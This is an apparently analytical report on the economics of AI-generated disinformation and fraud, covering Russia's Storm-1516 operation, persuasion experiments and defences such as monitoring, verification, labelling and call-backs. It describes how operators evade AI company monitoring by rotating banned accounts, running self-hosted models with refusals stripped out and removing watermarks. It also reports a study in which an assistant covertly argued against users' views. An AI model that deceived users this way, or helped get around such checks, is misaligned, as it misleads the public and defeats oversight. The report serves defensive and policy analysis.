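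Other fakes used no AI. Somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In another video, an actor accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count of false stories about the 2024 US election in which such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh, they were more than 20 times as common.

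This is convincing for a single fake, but less so for a steady supply. If each of the Bangladeshi operator's 300 false stories had cost $300 to produce by other means, the total would have been $90,000, probably far more than one person without a sponsor could afford. *WIRED*'s list also includes only cases that somebody noticed, and listing individual incidents is a poor way to find operations that depend on volume.

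AI's share of fact-checked claims has also grown since then. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found confirmed or suspected AI content in 24% of the claims it checked between January 2025 and March 2026, according to its report with the University of Westminster, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*. The figure would have been 8% a year earlier. But Full Fact can check only a limited number of claims, so its figures don't show whether the total number of false claims has grown. Some people who used to put false captions on real photographs probably now use AI instead.

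### Where demand is a weaker limit

The sceptics assume that people who want false stories can already find plenty. That is less certain in languages with little online content, and Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. The Bangladeshi operator made audio and video in Bengali for rural viewers who couldn't read well, whom no number of English articles would have reached. But the high count of cheap fakes in Bangladesh suggests that the country already had plenty of fabrications. Evidence is missing on whether people in such places watch more false stories once AI makes more of them.

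Public demand doesn't matter when a fabrication has to deceive only one person. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cites an African leader who contacted Emmanuel Macron because of an AI video about a coup in France. It also describes a fake video in which George Freeman, a Conservative member of Parliament, announced that he was joining another party. The video had only about 2,000 views, but the claim came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

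Tailoring messages to the recipient has clearer benefits in phishing than in mass politics. AI personalisation more than doubled phishing clicks in the largest trial, whereas experiments on tailored political messages have had mixed results. Getting someone to click on something that looks relevant to their work is easier than overcoming opinions they may have held for years.

Some operations aim only to make an opinion look popular, not to persuade anyone. The traditional method is to post the same text from many accounts. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI improves on this. They took copied posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19, and had a language model reword them. They then showed 1,200 people the copied posts, the reworded posts or unrelated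 ones.

Neither the copied posts nor the ones reworded by AI made people significantly more likely to believe the campaigns' claims overall. The reworded posts did make people think that more of the public agreed with the campaigns. The copied posts had an effect about 70% as large, which could have been chance, but so could the difference between the two versions. Unlike the reworded posts, the copied ones also made people less willing to share. Rewording with AI may therefore have helped a little, but the experiment provides no firm evidence that it works better than copying. AI's larger advantage may be that the software Dash and colleagues tried could not identify the reworded posts as AI-written.

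### Eleven stories about the Zelenskys

An operation can also succeed by changing what people talk about. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured this for Storm-1516, the Russian operation that DCWeekly belonged to. Between July 2023 and December 2024, Storm-1516 released 11 false stories that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his wife had bought luxuries, including yachts, a Bugatti, Cartier jewellery and a French vineyard.

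The stories' odd details made them easy to track. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before the jewellery story, and that story is difficult to discuss without using the word "Cartier". For each story, the researchers measured what share of the posts on X mentioning either of the Zelenskys also contained the story's keywords. They compared the four weeks before each release with the week of the release and the four weeks after it, which gave 99 weekly observations.

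They made the same comparison for Google searches. They also had a language model classify 40,000 posts by whether each implied that Zelensky was corrupt, to see whether the new stories added to such accusations or only replaced older ones. The table shows the average share before a release and the change afterwards, in percentage points.

| | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts implying corruption | Searches with the story's keywords |
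|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Week of release | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| One week later | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Two weeks later | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Four weeks later | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

A new story took up about 8% of the conversation about Zelensky in its first week. Accusations of corruption rose from about 10% of posts to 17%, so the stories added to existing accusations rather than only replacing them. By the following week, the increase had disappeared. Averaged over the 18 months, the 11 stories raised the share of posts implying corruption by about one percentage point.

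These are large effects for invented stories, but expressing them as percentages can exaggerate them. People posted about the Zelenskys an average of about 75,000 times a day, so 7.6% of an average week's posts is about 40,000. In the quietest weeks, it might be fewer than 10,000. The keyword count also includes posts that mocked or corrected a story, although corrections seem to have been rare, since the model classified only 0.3% of all the posts as fact-checks. The model missed 42% of the posts that human coders said implied corruption, but that should matter less for a comparison between weeks.

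Some of the posts could have come from fake accounts, but the results were similar or stronger when the researchers removed the accounts with the fewest followers, and the rise in searches suggests that real people were curious. None of this shows that readers believed the stories. Darren Linvill argues in an interview in Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that a campaign can influence politicians without changing anyone's mind, if it makes them think that their voters hold a certain view. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. More recently, Vice President JD Vance repeated a Storm-1516 story, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). We don't know whether either would have taken a different position without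 the stories.

### Cheap stories or paid influencers?

All 11 stories had help with distribution, so the study can't separate the effect of cheap production from that of promotion. Evidence about the campaign suggests that promotion mattered more. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, examined 77 Storm-1516 stories. It found that a single fake account sometimes posted a story first, and that paid influencers with large followings then spread it. Viginum found no widespread use of bots, although NewsGuard lists bot accounts among the operation's usual methods.

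Influencers can be cheap to hire. Warren and colleagues cite a CNN report in which a pro-Trump influencer said a Russian agent had paid him $100 to post a fake video of voter fraud. People who like a story don't need to be paid to share it, so if an operation paid ten influencers $100 each and got 40,000 posts about its story, each post would cost 2.5 cents. Musser's average for a comment written by hand is 44 cents.

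Storm-1516 also needed few stories. Researchers have attributed at least 65 to it over those 18 months, a little under one a week, which a small team could produce without AI. AI-generated filler did make DCWeekly look like a real newsroom, and NewsGuard lists AI personas among the operation's tools. But Linvill and Warren had already found in *Infektion's Evolution* (2023) that the campaign spread stories faster and more cheaply than its Soviet predecessors. Much of that saving came from the internet.

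The fabrications can be very simple. Lawfare describes one Storm-1516 video, aimed at Trump supporters, in which masked men wear uniforms without unit badges and there are no landmarks to reveal the location. Leaving out these details adds no expense and gives investigators less to check.

The operation has grown since the study period. Maitland and Lee (2025), in *400 and Counting*, report that in 2025 Russian influence operations overtook official state media as the main source of the false claims about the war that NewsGuard had debunked. They single out Storm-1516 as increasingly prolific. AI may be one reason for the growth, but the count of false claims doesn't show how much labour went into them.

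Both sides of the dispute can find support here. Linvill told Jackson that influencers bring the stories to communities that want to believe them, which fits the sceptics' argument about demand. But attention was easier to redirect than the sceptics suggested. People who already disliked Zelensky talked about Cartier jewellery once somebody gave them the story, though they had not been looking for stories about it.

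### Persuading without forging anything

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly test arguments, which needn't involve fabrication. For example, a chatbot can change someone's mind about a tax with accurate figures. A forged letter or fake video works differently because it offers apparent proof that people can pass on to others, so results about arguments don't automatically apply to fabrications.

AI is now more persuasive in argument than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Ordinary people moved their partners' ratings by 4.7 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including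 four world champions, moved ratings by 8.3 points after preparing for about eight hours, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

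Participants could barely tell when their partner was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt that the partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Cheap production has a real effect here, because an AI can produce another plausible claim for a fraction of a cent, while a debater needs time to research one. The findings also suggest that a propagandist who can get someone to talk to a chatbot has little reason to forge documents for the conversation.

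Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another of the experiments, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person for charity out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were being paid. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant argued against one group's opinions of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.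 Other participants used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

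Producing the arguments cost almost nothing, but there were few occasions to use them. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up easily. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

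Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. Among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for an argument received 2.4 times as many as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are probably too short to have much effect. They contained a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Pushing harder would also have a downside, because even these mild attempts made people rate the assistant as more biased and become less willing to keep using it.

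Small effects can still add up for a company with a very large audience. If the 1-point estimate is right, trying to covertly persuade a million users would change about 10,000 answers, the same number as 48,000 open conversations would. Outside propagandists can't do this because they don't have an assistant that a million people already use. Neither experiment tested fabricated evidence. It could work better than an argument in a short message, since a shocking video takes seconds to watch.

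### A fake video in the search results

Search engines and chatbots may give outside operators some of the reach they lack. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual abuse. The video was probably AI-generated, and researchers connected it to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people saw it within a day, before X suspended the account (Brandt 2026, *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Council on Foreign Relations).

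Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI summary above Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The summary cited pages that did not mention the matter. Brandt attributes these answers to a data void, a period when people are searching for a new claim and no reliable source has written about it yet.

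This gives the operator free delivery to people who have already shown an interest by asking. It could also make deception more likely to succeed, because someone who doubts an anonymous post may trust an answer from Google. Both effects would lower the cost per successful deception, and cheaper video alone would achieve neither. The Social Design Agency planned to get its edited pages into chatbots' answers, but Brandt finds it unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to do the same or was just lucky.

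For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All of them rejected the premise. The attack was in June and the test was in August, so fact-checkers had had time to respond. The two results are compatible if chatbots reliably reject old falsehoods but are vulnerable to new ones.

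An operation exploiting this gap needs a new story each time, and cheap production makes those stories easier to supply. A claim that survives for a day can do more damage during early voting than in midsummer. There is no public data on how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that day or whether the answers affected any votes.

### What British fact-checkers found

The Talarico video spread unusually far, and its accusation was unusually serious. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* examines a more ordinary mix of 112 items that Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers asked whether each item gave people a substantially false impression, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people were able to act on it and might do so.

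By this test, 46 items could have caused specific harm and 66 had little or no potential to do so. Of the 66, 17 were wrong only in minor ways, such as an AI picture of an event that had really happened. Another 19 were about trivial matters, and 24 did not convince enough people. People believed the other six but could do nothing harmful with the information. For example, many people believed a fake video of Hurricane Melissa, but most of them lived nowhere near the storm.

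The possible harms fell into eight areas. Some were direct, such as financial loss to scams, damage to health, abuse serious enough to affect its targets, and unrest or vigilante violence. Others would build up slowly, through less trust in the police and courts, changed attitudes to climate policy, greater openness to conspiracy theories, and shifts in broader political opinion. The researchers thought one image, which showed masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, could contribute to violence. Elon Musk shared it, and it received more than 1.7 million views.

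View counts were a poor guide to harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views each, more than half had little or no potential to cause harm. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage reached 1.8 million views, but many commenters called it fake. This supports the sceptics' point that producing and even spreading a fabrication is not enough to cause harm.

The proportions don't apply to AI content in general, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking. Researchers judged the 46 items to be potentially harmful, but this is not a count of people who were hurt. Some of the items may not have involved AI. Full Fact was unequivocal about its use in only 33 of the 112, partly because a human impersonator can sound much like a cloned voice.

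According to the report, some of the people behind political fakes probably want only the money that platforms pay for popular posts. Low costs matter to them because a creator who earns a few dollars from a typical video can't hire actors, but can afford to generate dozens of videos and see which ones spread.

### Denying what is real

Cheap fakes can also do harm through the liar's dividend, which requires only that people know convincing fakes exist, even if nobody believes one.

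The best experimental evidence comes from five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, which Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno published in the *American Political Science Review*. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed when participants saw video of the incident.

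Those experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available. If people stop treating video as proof, denying a real video may start to work too, but this would need to be tested. In the voice experiment by Müller and Choong, listeners were more suspicious of genuine recordings than in 2021, which suggests a change in that direction. A politician who denies a real recording today therefore probably has a more receptive audience.

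Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the tactic of dismissing real evidence as fake depends more on partisanship and trust than on technology. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape years before anyone could clone a voice cheaply, so the tactic doesn't need AI. But the benefit to liars, known as the liar's dividend, can still grow as fakes become more plausible. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think AI has changed political misinformation very little, list the liar's dividend among the real dangers of synthetic content.

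A fabrication can also provide false support for a denial. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, somebody circulated an AI image in which a man who looked like Arsen Ostrovsky, one of the wounded, smiled while a woman applied fake blood to his face. Responses included antisemitic abuse, threats and accusations that he had staged his injuries. The image is one of the few items in the British study whose replies showed harm to a particular person. Without AI, somebody would have needed to find a lookalike or a skilled photo editor within days.

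### Counting losses in fraud and politics

The sceptics' argument about demand hardly applies to fraud, because fraud doesn't depend on people looking for false content. Accounts clerks, for example, have to read the invoices they receive. A fraudster gets attention by posing as someone the victim already has to answer, so extra fabrications don't compete for a fixed amount of leisure time. Kapoor and Narayanan treat scams as a separate problem for related reasons. Four of their 78 cases were scam videos, and they note that a more sophisticated video might well make a scam more convincing.

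The money from one success can also cover the cost of many failed attempts. When each attempt gets cheaper, it becomes worth contacting people who would almost never fall for the trick, and any who do fall for it lose money.

A political operator has no such test of success, because nobody pays when a reader changes their mind and the operator may never find out that it happened. The Russian team in Latin America could take credit for events it had nothing to do with because its superiors had no easy way to check. Researchers therefore measure posts, searches or survey answers, which are indirect measures of the harm that people fear. A real effect on a close election could be too small for any of these methods to detect.

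Fraud losses are easier to add up, but the total doesn't show how much of the loss AI caused. Arup would have lost the same amount if the thieves had used a skilled human impersonator instead of AI. AI-generated receipts quickly became the majority of the fakes that one company caught, but that doesn't show that employees were stealing more. To attribute losses to cheaper fabrication, researchers would need to know how often fraudsters tried and how often they succeeded, both before and after they had AI. But victims and banks usually record only the successful attempts.

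## Can defences raise the cost again?

A defence can make a fabrication more expensive to produce, more expensive to deliver or less likely to succeed. The table applies three defences to the earlier example of a fraudster who uses a language model to draft false invoices.

| Defence | Cost to make | Cost to deliver | Chance of success | Cost per successful deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | $15 | 2% | $775 |
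| Production becomes ten times as expensive | $5.00 | $15 | 2% | $1,000 |
| Delivery becomes twice as expensive | $0.50 | $30 | 2% | $1,525 |
| Four in five companies phone the real supplier before paying | $0.50 | $15 | 0.4% | $3,875 |

The first defence only cancels the saving from AI. The phone calls raise the cost much more, because each failed attempt also wastes the money spent on delivery.

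### What a ban costs a propagandist

AI companies can monitor how people use their models and ban anyone who seems to be producing propaganda. Musser treats this as a charge on every draft. Let λ be the chance that a given draft leads to detection, and *P* the cost to the operator of each detection. Unusable drafts can give the operator away too, so the expected cost of a usable post rises by

*P* × λ ÷ *p*

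where *p* is the usable rate. Musser assumes that getting back in after a ban takes between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, which averages $6.84, and concedes that this may be generous to the defenders.

In the earlier example of a worker paid $4 an hour, a ban costs about $5, three-quarters of the drafts are usable, and AI saves 28 cents a post. Detecting 0.1% of drafts adds 0.7 cents to the cost of each usable post, detecting 1% adds 6.7 cents, and detecting about 4.2% cancels the saving.

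Musser's simulations give similar thresholds. Monitoring makes little difference at detection rates below about 0.1%. If 75% of the model's outputs are usable and no other model is available, an operator would go back to human writers at a detection rate of about 4% (95% range 0.9% to 12%). At 10%, the incentive to use the model is gone in nearly every simulation.

Four per cent is a demanding target because the company would have to ban the operator after an average of 25 drafts, which is half an hour's work for the reviewer in the example. Short political comments also look much like what ordinary users write.

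Bans may add little work for an operator. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Even if Anthropic had banned every account and each replacement had taken 75 minutes, the operator would have spent about 36 hours replacing them, or about seven minutes for each of the 300 false stories.

Musser's penalty covers only the time needed to regain access. A company that publishes what it finds can do more damage, because platforms may then remove the operation's accounts and websites. If exposure destroyed $10,000 worth of them, one detection in about 48,000 drafts would cancel the saving in the example.

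### Open models limit the charge

Operators can avoid monitoring altogether with an open model, which they download and run on their own equipment. If the monitored model has a usable rate of *p*₁ and the open one a lower rate of *p*₂, the monitored model remains the cheaper choice only while

*P* × λ < (cost of generating and reviewing one draft) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ *p*₂.

In the example, each draft costs 9 cents and a usable post from the monitored model costs 12 cents. An open model that performs 90% as well produces usable posts for 13.3 cents each. Monitoring can therefore add at most 1.3 cents a post, or about $133,000 over ten million posts, before the operator switches to the open model. It reaches that limit at a detection rate of 0.2%. A heavier penalty doesn't raise the limit, because it makes the operator switch sooner.

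Musser estimates under $250,000 over ten million posts for an open model that is 90% as good, provided both models have usable rates above 50%. The paper also gives $740,000 for usable rates of 75% and 70%, but that seems to be a mistake, because the gap between those two models is smaller and the paper's formula gives about $96,000 with its average inputs.

The fixed cost of switching to an open model protects against small operations. Musser estimates that if an operator had to spend $600 adapting an open model to match a monitored one with a 0.1% detection rate, the switch would pay off after about 130,000 posts. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, argues more generally that open models replace a company's fees with the costs of computing, engineering and checking, so a cheaper model that makes more mistakes can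 cost more overall.

Open models are now only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

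None of these benchmarks measures the usable rate for propaganda. Much older models could already write short posts, so a lag of a few months probably makes hardly any difference for that task. If the closed model's usable rate were 99% and the open one's 98%, monitoring could add only about $9,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

The lag may matter more for harder work. In the earlier example of 50 consistent documents for a fake company, a model that gets 99% of single documents right produces a flawless set nearly eight times as often as one that gets 95% right. If the forger discards every flawed set, monitoring could add more than six times the cost of generating and checking each set before the weaker model became cheaper.

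### Small models at home

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models small enough to run on consumer hardware could maintain political personas. Four models wrote 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions as eight characters, such as a sarcastic far-right one. The character's description affected the results more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, they kept more closely to the assigned ideology and became more extreme.

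The test is weaker evidence about whether the replies would convince people. Another copy of one of the four models, rather than human readers, scored how well the replies fitted the character. However, Olejnik cites an earlier persuasion study in which a specially trained 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat GPT-4o in several settings.

Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind DCWeekly, has already switched to self-hosted models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), which calls the operation CopyCop, finds that it very likely runs altered versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers, with funding from Russian military intelligence. The models are small and date from 2024. Some published articles contained the model's replies to its instructions, including a request for clarification. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's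 refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would lower the share of its output that is usable.

Monitoring may not have been the main reason for the switch. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, publicly complained that Western models were biased against Russian views. An operator can use less of the output from a model that refuses requests or softens the message.

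Many other operators haven't switched away from monitored models, even though doing so would apparently save them money. OpenAI and Anthropic keep catching operators on their models, including some who came back after a ban. Musser allows for this, since a propagandist may value a familiar product more than a small saving. As long as these operators stay, monitoring costs them more than calculated and gives investigators evidence they would not otherwise have.

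### Checking who is paying for the advertisement

A phone-verified fake account usually costs cents, so its owner loses very little when a platform removes it. An identity check could raise that loss, because getting one account through might cost a fraudster $40 to $62 at OnlyFake's prices. That is a large expense for an account that spends $100 on advertising before the platform bans it, but a trivial one if it spends $10,000. Identity checks are therefore effective only if the platform also bans accounts quickly.

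According to internal documents obtained by Reuters and reported in Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, Meta found in its own tests that verifying all advertisers immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29% in markets that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's government reports much larger falls, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. But the government had also introduced its own AI system for scanning advertisements, a portal for public reports and partnerships to detect scams, so verification can't explain all of the decline.

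Taiwan's law worked partly because regulators threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta quickly complied.

The fraudsters' easiest response was to advertise elsewhere, and Meta's software did this for them. When it could not show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, it showed them more often in other countries. When a reporter set up test scam ads, the system excluded Taiwan and Singapore but still offered other markets (Taipei Times, 2025). The 29% fall in one country therefore overstates the fall worldwide.

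Verification is also expensive for the platform. A vendor quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser, and Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and that losing some of them could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Meta's spokesperson said that verification works best alongside other measures and that 70% of the company's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers.

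Meta has also tried charging suspected fraudsters more for advertising. The Reuters articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* report that Meta banned advertisers only when its software rated fraud at least 95% certain, and made likely scammers below that threshold pay more to win an ad auction. Meta says scam reports fell in tests and revenue fell slightly. The higher price raises the delivery cost without requiring certainty, but Meta also collects that money and keeps the customer.

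Meta's crackdown on advertising from China shows that enforcement works only if it is sustained. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta says the team was always meant to be temporary.

### Spare websites

Takedowns work best against something that takes time to replace, such as a site with regular readers. AI makes it easier to keep replacements ready. Recorded Future found at least 300 websites that Storm-1516 had set up in 2025. Of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the operation's own fabrications or appeared on social media. The other 29 published news stories rewritten by a model, so they would already look established if the operators needed them.

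The operation also hosted copies of some French sites at the addresses of other sites in the network, so that blocking one address would not remove the material.

### Labels and signed records

Provenance records are signed data attached to a file that show how the file was made and edited. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A watermark is a signal inside the image, sound or text itself that software can look for. Both could make a fabrication less likely to succeed if the audience sees the result of the check.

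Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169. In a second test in March 2026, described in Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

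Some of these failures are easy to fix. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, whereas Meta did not seem to attach C2PA records to the output of its own generator. Laws in California and the European Union have required AI companies to offer public detection tools since August 2026. But Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found no dedicated tool at seven of 13 companies, and only one of the available tools recognised all the test images from its own company's generator.

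Even if labelling worked perfectly, fabricators could easily use a generator that doesn't mark its output. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that people can run open models without any marking, and can remove a marking method built into the model. In 2023 Musser considered it an open question whether researchers could develop watermarks that survive such changes. Labels therefore mostly affect people who use popular tools and don't try to avoid labelling. These may include many of the creators who make false videos for advertising money, but probably not well-funded intelligence services. If viewers come to expect labels, an unlabelled fake may look more trustworthy.

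Signed records are more useful for proving that something is genuine. A newsroom that accepts only photographs with an intact record from a trusted camera doesn't have to recognise fakes. But it also rejects real photographs from witnesses whose phones don't create such records.

Authentication checks have to be designed carefully. Microsoft Research's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) examines combinations of C2PA records, watermarks and digital fingerprints, which match a file against known copies. Only 20 of 60 combinations gave high confidence under realistic attacks, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. All 20 depended on a valid signed record, either attached to the file or found through a watermark. Microsoft's researchers recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results.

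### Detecting AI is different from detecting deception

Software that recognises AI-written text has become quite good. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, including news, reviews and résumés, and on matching passages by each of four AI models. The best detector, a commercial product called Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. It also did well on texts under 50 words and on AI text that another program had reworded to avoid detection. A free detector based on an older model did little better than chance on most types of text.

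Detectors also differ in price. Jabarian and Imas calculate that Pangram cost half as much per correctly identified AI passage as one commercial rival and just over a third as much as the other. They expect an arms race and recommend regular audits, because results on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

The larger problem for a platform is that honest people use AI too. Suppose that 1% of a million posts come from an influence operation that writes everything with AI, and that a fifth of the other posts are also AI-written. A detector that catches 99% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.5% of human text would flag about 210,000 posts, fewer than one in 20 of them from the operation. Such a detector is more useful on a site that bans AI text, as a customer review site might.

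Asking whether a message is deceptive avoids this problem. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, a model that did this caught 97% of phishing emails. For influence operations, Olejnik suggests looking for accounts whose views and tone stay unnaturally constant across discussions. That might work until operators instruct their models to vary more, and Olejnik did not test it on real accounts.

### Phoning the real person

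In a call-back, staff confirm a request by phoning the person or company on a number they already have, not one given in the message, so it hardly matters how convincing the fabrication is.

The cost of a call doesn't depend on how cheap fakes become, either. A five-minute call costs $2.88 at the US wage that Heiding and colleagues used. If calls expose every fraud, calling saves more than it costs on average when the share of false requests is above the level in this table.

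| Money at stake | Share of requests that must be false |
|---|---|
| $100 expense claim | 1 in 35 |
| $5,000 invoice | 1 in 1,700 |
| $50,000 transfer to a new account | 1 in 17,000 |
| $25 million, as at Arup | 1 in 8.7 million |

Calling back is therefore an obvious precaution for large transfers but a poor one for small claims such as taxi receipts. The fraudster's cheapest responses are to ask for sums too small to trigger a call, or to look for companies whose staff skip the call when a senior manager seems to be in a hurry. Because of the second response, the real success rate depends on whether staff usually make the call. If staff at only half the companies did so, the cost per successful deception in the invoice example would be $1,550 instead of $3,875.

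### When does checking get cheaper too?

Comparing the price of one check with the price of one fake understates the defender's burden, because most of the items checked are genuine. A fairer figure is

cost per fabrication caught = *k* ÷ (*f* × *h*)

where *k* is the cost of one check, *f* the share of items that are fabrications and *h* the share of fabrications that the check catches.

Desai and colleagues paid 2.7 cents per document to identify AI-written documents with GPT-6.1 Sol. If one document in 1,000 is a fabrication and the model catches 97% of them, each catch costs about $28. GPT-6 Luna can write a document of that length for about a twentieth of a cent. Catching a fabrication therefore costs more than 50,000 times as much as writing one, although the gap shrinks quickly once delivery costs are included. Each catch also costs less when fabrications are more common, because fewer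 documents have to be checked to find one.

Advertiser verification looks better by this measure. A 2022 analysis by Meta found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products. If checking every new advertiser cost $20 each and stopped 29% of this group, each one stopped would cost about $99. This estimate is rough because the 29% refers to scam advertisements rather than advertisers, and selling low-quality products isn't necessarily fraud.

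When a model can do the whole check by reading, AI lowers *k* about as fast as it lowers the cost of making fakes. Spam filtering and matching receipts to card records are two examples. The matching has to be automatic to be worthwhile, because the AI-generated receipts in AppZen's data came to about $850 per company, which would pay for fewer than 300 five-minute checks by a person.

Checks that depend on the outside world don't get cheaper as quickly. A model can find the earliest copy of a video in seconds, but somebody may still have to phone a hospital or wait for a ministry to reply. Fact-checkers can offset some of this cost by applying one investigation to every copy of a story. Reworded copies make this harder, though a model that compares meaning rather than exact wording should recognise many of them.

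Speed can be a bigger problem for fact-checkers than the number of stories. Storm-1516 released fewer than one story a week in the 18 months that Warren and colleagues studied, which a few fact-checking organisations could keep up with. But the extra accusations against Zelensky had disappeared by the week after each release. AI therefore helps fact-checkers if it shortens an investigation from a week to a day, even at the same cost.

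Operators can also imitate fact-checkers. In July 2025 Storm-1516 began publishing as Truefact, an invented fact-checking organisation with sites in languages including Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future still recommends debunking because it gives search engines and chatbots accurate material to find, but those systems must then distinguish real fact-checkers from fake ones.

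## How do developers and governments use the cost in risk assessments?

Before releasing a model, an AI company has to judge how much worse it could make fraud and propaganda, and governments increasingly tell companies which risks to assess. A fall in the cost of fabrication is one of the first changes that companies or governments could observe. Yet the companies' written procedures mention cost only briefly, and none gives a figure for the cost of producing a deception.

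### What does a model add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess "marginal risk", meaning the risk that a model adds to what already exists. They designed it for open models, but it works for others too. An analyst has to:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources;
2. describe how serious the threat already is without the model;
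3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that the model makes things worse despite those defences;
5. work out how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

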